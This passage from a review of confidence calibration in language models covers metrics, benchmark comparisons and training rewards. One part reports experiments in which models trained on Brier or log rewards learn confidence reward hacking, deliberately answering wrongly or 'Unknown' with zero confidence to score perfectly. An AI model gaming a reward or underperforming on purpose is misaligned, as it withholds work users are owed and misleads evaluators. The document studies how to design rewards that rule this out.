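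The same habit gives a much worse ECE on harder questions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and the model got 47% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.546, about as low as the smaller model's on SQuAD, but an ECE of 0.465. The smaller model's low ECE on SQuAD therefore seems to come more from the easy questions than from any ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

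### Recalibrating the hidden-state classifier

The classifier was underconfident, largely because of how Alves and Vermeersch trained it. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones three to one in the training data, so they balanced the two by giving each right answer a third of the weight of a wrong one. This divides the odds that an answer is right by about three, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1, gets odds of 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. The grading also contributed, because most test questions had more than one acceptable reference answer, whereas the training questions had only one. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference, the calibration error fell by about half.

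They then applied Platt scaling, which replaces each score $p$ with

$$p' = \sigma(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b)$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and $\sigma$ converts it back into a probability. They fitted the two numbers $a$ and $b$ on nine-tenths of the test answers and applied them to the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had covered every answer. The classifier's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and its calibration error from 0.07 to 0.0001. The ranking, and with it the AUROC of 0.88, stayed the same. The Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of all the methods.

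The same correction lowered the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.07 to 0.009, but the Brier score stayed at 0.15. Calibration error was then almost zero for every method, so ranking the methods by Brier score ranked them by resolution.

A company that uses the scores only to decide which answers to check could skip this step. It needs graded answers to choose a threshold, and from those it can see that 95% of the answers scoring above 0.53 on the uncorrected classifier are right. Someone who read 0.53 as a probability would expect an answer at the threshold to be right only about half the time, and would probably set the threshold much higher, sending many good answers to review.

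### Low resolution without clustering

Low resolution can have causes other than too few distinct values. The typed-decision model, an open release called Laya, produces scores over a continuous range. Its calibration error of 0.005 is the lowest of any method, and the answers in each part of the range are right about as often as the scores imply. But its resolution is 0.029, less than half the classifier's. Right and wrong answers get similar scores over much of the range, and only 0.2% of the answers can be accepted at the 95% requirement.

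The judging call also has a resolution of 0.029, but its coverage at the 90% accuracy requirement is far lower (0.5%, against 57.3%). It uses only 13 distinct confidence values. A threshold of 0.5 accepts nearly nine in ten answers with 87% accuracy, while any threshold strict enough to reach 90% accepts only one answer in 200. Clustering confidence reports on a few values can therefore reduce coverage in a way that resolution doesn't measure.

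Resolution also doesn't show how well a score works at a strict accuracy requirement. It averages over all the answers, while coverage at 95% depends on whether the answers with the highest scores are free of errors. The token log-probability has four-fifths of the classifier's resolution but a quarter of its coverage at 95%. Anyone with a particular accuracy requirement should measure coverage at that requirement.

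### One small model, mostly on SQuAD

The classifier had the advantage of training on graded answers, which the stated confidence, the judging call and the token log-probability did not use, but this doesn't explain its whole lead. Alves and Vermeersch trained three other classifiers on the same graded answers, using only the text of the passage, question and answer. These reached an AUROC of 0.80 and covered between 9% and 23% of the answers at 95% accuracy. The hidden state apparently contains information about correctness that these classifiers could not extract from the text.

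A more serious limitation is that 98.5% of the test questions came from SQuAD. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, the judging call had an AUROC of 0.66 and the hidden-state classifier had 0.62, but the sample is too small to tell which is better.

Alves and Vermeersch also tried the classifier, without retraining, on 8,724 questions from six other collections, which included biomedical abstracts and school textbooks. The language model's accuracy fell to 65%. The classifier still had the highest AUROC on every collection, but its coverage at 95% accuracy dropped from 62.1% to 20.7%. Even this figure is a best case, because they chose the threshold using the same answers on which they measured it. If a company had kept the old threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of its unchecked answers would have fallen from 95% to 88% without any warning. (No other score covered more than 0.4% of the new answers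 at 95% accuracy.)

The study is a preprint, and its code is not public. Egen AI, a consulting company, funded the study and employs both authors. They acknowledge that one small model produced both the stated confidence and the judging calls, so a larger model might do better at either.

### Clustering in larger models

Larger models' stated confidence also clusters on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence between 0 and 100 on about 3,100 questions in science, arithmetic, common misconceptions and other subjects. Each model used 15 to 28 distinct values, and its three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of the questions.

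These reports were still useful despite the clustering. GPT-5.2's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88, the same as the hidden-state classifier on SQuAD, and an ECE of 0.08. A few confidence values can rank answers quite well if the model uses each one often enough and their success rates differ.

The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to accept. It reportedly gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, while its overall accuracy was 78%. If so, its most confident answers were hardly more accurate than the rest, and its AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. They averaged these figures over three sets of questions, which may explain part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it.

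The clustering may partly result from how researchers read the number. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, used eight distinct confidence values when classifying short movie reviews, and that more than half of its confidence reports were exactly 95%. A model that writes "95" has also assigned some probability to other digits, and those probabilities can differ between two answers that both received 95. Weighting the digits by their probabilities gave finer scores and a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of answers rejected.

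Some researchers draw that trade-off as a straight line between two thresholds, as if a user could accept any number of answers in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues also warn that users can't do this when scores are clustered. In their tests, drawing steps instead of lines moved one method from best to worst.

### ECE and AUROC across 80 models

Tao and colleagues made the broadest comparison of ECE and AUROC. They tested 80 models from 2025 and earlier on MMLU-Pro and extracted confidence in three ways: from a number the model stated, from its token probabilities, and from hedging words such as "probably", which another model converted into a number. The two measures were only weakly correlated across models, and nearly uncorrelated when the confidence came from hedging.

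The stated numbers show how differently the two measures can rank models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.880 | 0.025 | 0.778 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.915 | 0.075 | 0.578 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.470 | 0.465 | 0.546 |

Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, has a lower ECE than GPT-4.1, but high accuracy again made a low ECE easy to get. Its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as badly as the small model's did on SQuAD. Qwen3-235B does well on both measures, so a model can have both good calibration and good separation.

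Both measures improved with model size. Among the non-reasoning Qwen3 models, going from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.663 to 0.228 and raised its AUROC from 0.526 to 0.689. Reasoning before answering also helped, and several models reached an AUROC of about 0.79. These results suggest that stated confidence failed almost completely on SQuAD partly because the models were small.

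Two features of the study limit what these figures can show. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of the responses on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence. Some reasoning models ran out of space before finishing, so the dropped questions were probably harder than average. Garbled responses also distorted the hedging scores. The model that rated the hedging gave these responses low confidence, and they were usually wrong, so the smallest Qwen3 model got an AUROC of 0.763, higher than the largest ordinary one.

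### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench*, a more recent comparison by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and stated its confidence. The questions are split equally among spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

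The Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The paper makes the common mistake of treating these as calibration scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so its uncertainty term is 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, and its skill score is 1 − 0.103/0.143, or about 0.28. A human volunteer who had one minute per question and access to the internet scored 0.105, almost the same, with an accuracy of only 70.5%. The volunteer's uncertainty term is 0.208 and the skill score about 0.50. Relative to their own base rates, then, the human's confidence was considerably more informative than the model's. (The volunteer's accuracies in the four categories average 66%, which doesn't match the reported 70.5%, but the lower figure would widen the gap.)

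Much of that information may be about the type of question. The volunteer was right on 92% of the spatial questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone who reported only the average accuracy for each category would have a resolution of about 0.07, more than half of the volunteer's margin over the base rate. A company whose questions are all of one type would gain nothing from that part of the information.

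Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the baseline for someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence. That alone doesn't show poor calibration, because a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% is calibrated but scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, was poorly calibrated. It scored 0.367, and since the uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, its calibration error must exceed its resolution by at least 0.117 (ignoring binning). Most of its confidence reports were either near 25% or above 80%, and it was far too confident in the upper group. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, and its higher-confidence answers were right more often.

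### Signal detection and the information in a confidence score

Psychologists who study self-monitoring in people face a similar problem, because someone who performs a task better may appear to have better insight into their own errors. Signal detection theory, a set of statistical methods from perception research, offers a way to separate performance from insight. In a task with two possible responses, d′ measures how well a person tells the two cases apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ below 1 means that the person's confidence carries less information than the evidence behind their answers would allow.

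The ratio doesn't work for open questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) points out that a model writing out an answer isn't choosing between two responses, so there is no ordinary d′. If researchers calculate both numbers from confidence and correctness, the ratio will be close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli withdrew his own earlier results for this reason. The objection also seems to apply to Dai and Wang, who used the ratio to argue that models report confidence better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. Their meta-d′, which doesn't depend on the ratio, was also higher on average for the 0 to 20 scale.

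In place of the ratio, Cacioli measures the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of correctness, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is how many of those bits knowing the confidence removes. The share $I/H$ is the log-loss equivalent of dividing resolution by the uncertainty term in the Brier score. It is 0 for a base-rate reporter such as A in the opening example. For B and C it is 0.21 bits out of 0.88, or 0.24.

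He applied this to the token probabilities of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across 224,000 answers to factual questions. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate model, at 63%, but had the least informative confidence, with a share of 0.15. The least accurate, a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, was right 48% of the time and had a share of 0.30. Accuracy and information were unrelated on a second set of questions, so the TriviaQA result doesn't show that more accurate models generally have less informative confidence. The more informative a model's confidence, the more its accuracy rose when its least confident answers were excluded, though this pattern is based on only four models.

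AUROC ranks these four models in the same order, and Cacioli acknowledges that the two measures coincide on his data. The signal-detection analysis adds more by measuring the spread of the scores. In some models, the scores of right answers vary more than those of wrong answers, and in others the reverse is true. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, errors become rarer among the answers with the very highest scores in the first case but not in the second. AUROC doesn't capture this difference, which could matter to a company with a strict accuracy requirement.

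### Where stated confidence separates answers well

The most favorable results for stated confidence come from a small study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026). On 99 questions from TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, with an ECE below 0.05 for both. These results are better than any in the SQuAD comparison and involved no training on graded answers.

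These results rest on very few errors, however. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 eight, so one additional high-confidence mistake could have lowered either AUROC by about 0.1. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the samples can settle close comparisons. Eight or nine errors are also too few to show reliably how many answers a company could accept while keeping accuracy at 95% or 97%, especially as both models were already right more than 90% of the time.

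Grading errors matter more when a model makes few real errors. The automatic grader had wrongly rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5, which would have made justified confidence look like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues corrected these but checked only the answers marked wrong, so they could have missed wrong answers that the grader accepted. Cacioli's original grader wrongly rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, often because the right answer was inside a longer sentence. After he fixed this, the model whose confidence had appeared most informative dropped to third of four.

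In the small study, agreement between repeated answers was worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. With three extra answers per question, agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, and all the extra answers matched DeepSeek Flash's original answer on four of its nine errors. Tao and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, where agreement with ten extra answers had an AUROC of 0.817 and stated confidence had 0.689. The better choice probably depends on the model, the questions and the number of extra answers a company is willing to pay for.

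Stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and, in a second call, asked the model how likely the answer was to be right, using three wordings with the same meaning. Switching from the original wording to either of the other two moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, so a company that changes its prompt would need to choose its threshold again.

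## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a language model to state better-calibrated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding a Brier penalty to the reward for right answers. They tested the trained model on HotpotQA, a reading test whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. A model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence would have had an even lower ECE, so this figure alone doesn't show that the trained model learned anything about individual answers. Other results show that it did learn something, though much less than the drop in ECE suggests.

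The usual training method for questions with checkable answers is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B this way and then asked it for its confidence. It nearly always gave 90% or more, although 37% of its answers were wrong.

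### A reward for correctness and calibration

Their alternative is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.2, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one −0.04.

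Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Whatever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by stating $q = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0 earns nothing.

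Averaged over many questions, the reward is the accuracy $b$ minus the Brier score. Substituting the three-term partition gives

$$\text{average reward} = b^2 + \text{resolution} - \text{calibration error}$$

A model that always reports its base rate $b$ receives an average reward of $b^2$, and one that gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones receives more. The reward therefore favors confidence that is informative as well as calibrated, whereas a reward based on ECE would favor only calibration. Experiments are needed to measure how much resolution a model gains, and whether its trained reports express a belief is a separate question.

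### HotpotQA results

Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one and a third with neither. All 1,000 test questions came with both.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
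| Correctness reward, token probabilities of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correctness reward, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Constant confidence of 0.621 (arithmetic) | 62.1% | 0.50 | 0.235 | 0 |

The Brier score in the last row is calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and equals 0.621 × 0.379, or 0.235. RLCR lowered the Brier score by 0.16 relative to ordinary training. A constant confidence report would have lowered it by 0.135, about five-sixths as much, without any information about individual questions. The remaining 0.025 corresponds to a skill score of about 0.11, compared with 0.29 for reporter B in the opening example.

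That remainder is small but probably real. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, and the model used the whole range of confidence, with many reports between 0.4 and 0.8 and higher accuracy at higher confidence. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and chose among them by vote. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote, averaged over seven tests. If the model had stated the same confidence every time, the weighting would not have changed the result. The test may also understate what the model learned. Every test question came with the paragraphs needed to answer it, so the questions probably varied less in difficulty than those in training, which limits the resolution any model could achieve.

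The token probabilities had the best AUROC and nearly the worst ECE. The model usually reaches its answer in its reasoning before writing it out, so almost all the probabilities are close to 1. Their order is still informative, and recalibration would preserve it. RLCR therefore ranked answers to HotpotQA questions no better than the ordinary model's token probabilities did.

RLCR did better on new kinds of question. On six other tests, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, it had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities. Its average ECE was 0.21, which is still high, compared with 0.42 for the token probabilities. The ordinary model got a misleadingly good calibration score on one of these tests, CommonsenseQA. It stated between 85% and 100% confidence on everything, which happened to match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where all the models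 were right about 90% of the time.

RLCR helped other models less. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B (61.3% accuracy) and Qwen3-8B (61.8%). Compared with ordinary training, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3. But a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have had a Brier score of about 0.24 for either model. OLMo's trained confidence scored no better, at 0.24, and Qwen3's scored worse, at 0.28. Still, an AUROC of 0.58 for each model suggests that both models' reports contained a little information.

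The written analysis seems to improve more than calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR version of Qwen2.5-7B to skip it, the ECE rose only to 0.09, but the Brier score rose to 0.23, close to the 0.236 that a constant confidence would score. These margins are rough because the published scores are given to two decimals. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the analysis did little without the reward.

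### Earning a perfect score by failing

The argument for proper scoring rules assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome, but a language model chooses the answers it states its confidence in, so it can influence whether they are correct. If all its answers are wrong, the uncertainty term $b(1-b)$ is zero.

Suppose the reward were only the negative Brier score, $-(q-y)^2$. A model that states its true chance of being right then expects

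$$-p(1-p)$$

The highest possible expected reward is 0, which the model gets if it is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. On a hard question, it may have no way to be sure of a right answer, but it can always write nonsense and give it a confidence of 0. Getting better at the question can even lower the expected reward, which falls from −0.21 to −0.25 when the model's chance of being right rises from 30% to 50%.

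Damani and colleagues tried this reward on the model that had learned to answer 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00. They then applied the same reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score 0.24, almost exactly what a base-rate reporter would get.

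RLCR avoids the collapse by adding a reward of 1 for correctness. The same bonus is not enough with the log score, which is also strictly proper. The reward is then $1 + \ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With $q = p$, the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong, reported with a confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct gets an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The expected reward is −0.073 at a 60% chance and 0.30 at an 80% chance, and it crosses zero at about $p = 0.648$. Below that probability, the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

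The expected reward falls until $p$ reaches about 0.27 and rises afterwards. A model with a 40% chance of being right can gain a little by improving its answer slightly, but it would gain more by giving up entirely. Training may or may not lead it to do so.

Damani and colleagues built a small task in which a model should easily learn to give wrong answers with a confidence of 0. The model sees up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and has to predict the next draw, but it may also answer "−1", which is never right. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the log reward, soon answered "−1" with a confidence of 0 on almost every question. Its accuracy was 0, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00. With RLCR's reward, the same model was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.22. The model trained with the log reward therefore had the better ECE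 and Brier score, despite its accuracy of 0.

The log reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the questions and the model's size.

### Which rewards rule it out

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behavior confidence reward hacking. They worked out which rewards give a model no reason for it. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A model that honestly states $c = p$ expects

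$$E(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$$

For honesty to be the best policy, a tiny change in the stated confidence must neither help nor hurt, which means that

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

In addition, $f$ must never fall as confidence rises, and $g$ must never rise. The reward must also not favor worse answers, so $E(p)$ must not fall as $p$ rises. The slope of $E(p)$ is $f(p) - g(p)$ plus the left-hand side of the honesty condition, which is zero, so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Since the gap between $f$ and $g$ never shrinks as confidence rises, it is enough to check this at the lowest confidence.

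RLCR's reward just passes the test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. If the Brier penalty counts double, the reward fails, because at a confidence of 0 a right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The expected reward for an answer with honestly stated confidence is then $p(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. This is negative for any chance between 0 and 50%. The log reward fails more badly, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

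Giving the log penalty less weight makes the loophole smaller. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, giving up yields a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. Tan and colleagues note that setting a minimum allowed confidence could close the rest of the loophole.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with these rewards. The table gives its accuracy in percent on two collections of mathematics questions, HotpotQA, and a harder HotpotQA variant with two of the paragraphs missing.

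| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness + log score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness + double Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + small log score | 31.4 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| RLCR's reward | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |

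Pure Brier and log rewards, without a bonus for correctness, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. With the bonus, the damage depended on the questions. On ordinary HotpotQA, the model's accuracy was just above the 65% threshold for the log reward, and the reward did little damage. On DeepMath, accuracy was below the threshold even on the easy questions, and the model stopped answering. In the HotpotQA variant, the doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The model apparently learned to give up selectively, sometimes writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

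The thresholds show when a model would get more reward by failing, but not whether it will learn to fail during training, and Tan and colleagues leave that problem open. Accuracy on the hard BigMath questions, for example, was 32%, well below the 50% threshold for the doubled Brier penalty, but it hardly changed.

### AUROC also improves when a model gives up

It would be natural to add AUROC or resolution to the report, since both expose a base-rate reporter. They don't expose a model that fails on purpose. Take a model that answers 500 questions with a 90% chance of being right and 500 with a 40% chance, and states those chances honestly. Now suppose that it writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 on the harder half. (This example is arithmetic, not an experiment.)

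| | Honest effort | Gives up on the harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 45% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.063 | 0.203 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.045 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Average reward, RLCR | 0.485 | 0.405 |
| Average reward, double Brier | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Every measure of confidence is as good or better after the model gives up, and only accuracy gets worse. The gain comes from resolution, while the uncertainty term rises from 0.228 to 0.248 because accuracy moves closer to one half. Someone evaluating a model trained on its own confidence therefore needs its accuracy too, preferably compared with the accuracy of the same model trained only for correctness.

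Answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is at least honest, and some users would prefer it to an answer with a 40% chance of being correct. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled whether a model should abstain or speculate at low confidence. But a user who gets "Unknown" cannot recover the 40% answer, which they could have ignored if it had come with an accurate label.

Even a reward that passes their test, and so gives no incentive to fail, can lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues tried one that gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which punishes overconfidence especially hard. Accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was 33.1%, against 53.1% with the correctness reward. This may be because the reward gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 30% to 40% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness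 alone, 0.07 under RLCR and 0.04 under this reward.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Several methods from 2026 aim to make confidence better separate right answers from wrong ones, or at least measure how well confidence does so. *CALIBER* asks a model for two confidence reports, one before it starts reasoning and one after it answers. Training compares the first report with the share of right answers among the model's several attempts at the same question, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. Both comparisons use squared error, and the model also earns a reward for correctness.

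The paper compares this with simplified versions of other methods on 1,000 mathematics problems. In the table, the model states its confidence only before reasoning under CoCA-lite, and the constant, again calculated by arithmetic, is each model's accuracy.

| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
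| 7B, CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 30B, RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.110 | 0.144 |
| 30B, CoCA-lite | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |

The larger CoCA-lite model is effectively a base-rate reporter, although it was not designed to be one. Its ECE is within 0.001 of the best in the comparison. *CALIBER* describes how such a collapse can happen. The training method compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. If all the attempts start with nearly the same confidence, their confidence rewards are also nearly the same, so the model has little to learn from. In early trials of the two-report method, the first report shrank to a few values and never recovered. The remedy was to train that report alone for the first 400 of the 500 training steps with the smaller model and the first 100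 with the larger one.

CALIBER clearly improved on RLCR with the smaller model. With the larger model, CALIBER had a slightly lower ECE, but RLCR had a better AUROC and Brier score. The in-domain figures somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods, because the paper chose which stage of training to report using ECE and AUROC on the same test problems.

On unfamiliar questions, a model's confidence reports can still be poor after a large improvement in calibration. The smaller CALIBER model correctly answered 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Its ECE was 0.296, far better than the 0.789 of the model trained only for correctness. But its Brier score was 0.163, worse than the 0.048 it would have scored by reporting 5% confidence on every question. Its confidence still contained some information about which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.669.

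### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DCPO, a method that applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The model therefore gets no direct reward for failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation, and their model ended up stating close to its average accuracy on every question. However, they started from a model that had already finished its training for correctness, whereas DCPO trains both parts together.

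On five sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 with RLCR. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. On MATH-500, where both models were right 90.2% of the time, DCPO had an AUROC of 0.861 and RLCR 0.782. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition, the AUROCs were 0.951 and 0.621, though the AIME has only 30 problems a year. The advantage was small in programming, with AUROCs of 0.796 and 0.785 on one version of LiveCodeBench.

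Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's lower accuracy to a conflict between learning to be right and learning to be less confident. The comparison is less clear than the averages suggest, because a model trained only for correctness averaged 60.4% when it just answered but 57.4%, close to RLCR's average, when it also had to state a confidence. RLCR was more accurate than that model with stated confidence on three of the five sets and less accurate on the two AIME sets, the hardest. That would fit $p^2$, which rises slowly when the chance of success is low, but there are too few problems to tell whether this is the cause.

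Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward is not a proper score. It penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target, which is a mix of the answer's correctness and the model's success rate on the question. Suppose the model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right minimizes the expected gap by stating 0.85, whereas it would minimize a squared penalty by stating 0.70. This flaw evidently did not ruin DCPO's calibration in practice.

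### Ranking answers to the same question

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, directly train models to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The models make eight attempts at each multiple-choice question about an image. The training penalizes a model unless each right attempt has a confidence at least 0.05 higher than each wrong attempt at the same question. A second penalty applies if confidence isn't lower when the image is blurred or otherwise degraded.

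With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the ranking penalty alone raised average accuracy from 62.6% to 65.6%, but it also raised the ECE from 0.330 to 0.340. With both penalties, accuracy was 63.4%, the ECE was 0.284 and the Brier score was 0.300. Always reporting a confidence equal to the average accuracy would have given a lower Brier score, about 0.23, so the model's stated confidence was still far too high to take literally.

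They might still rank answers well, but Cui and colleagues report only accuracy, ECE and the Brier score. None of these isolates the separation between correct and incorrect answers that the ranking penalty is supposed to produce. AUROC would have measured it at least partly. The penalty compares attempts at the same question, but a user deciding which answers to check needs to compare answers to different questions. A model could learn to make the first comparison without getting better at the second.

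## Language models forecasting world events

Unlike a model that grades its own answers, a model that forecasts whether a bill will pass or a team will win cannot influence the outcome, so it can't improve its Brier score by failing on purpose. In forecasting, the base rate is the share of questions that resolve "yes", and the uncertainty term depends only on the questions.

Many of the world events that language models forecast also have prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if the event happens. A price of 60 cents amounts to a forecast of about 60%, and anyone can look it up. For someone who knows the price, a model's forecast is useful only if it adds information that the price doesn't reflect.

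### Polymarket questions without any news

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between 2021 and 2026. The models received only the question, without news, search results or prices. The table covers the questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. The constant forecast is the observed share of "yes" outcomes, and the skill scores are calculated from the published Brier scores.

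| Model | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
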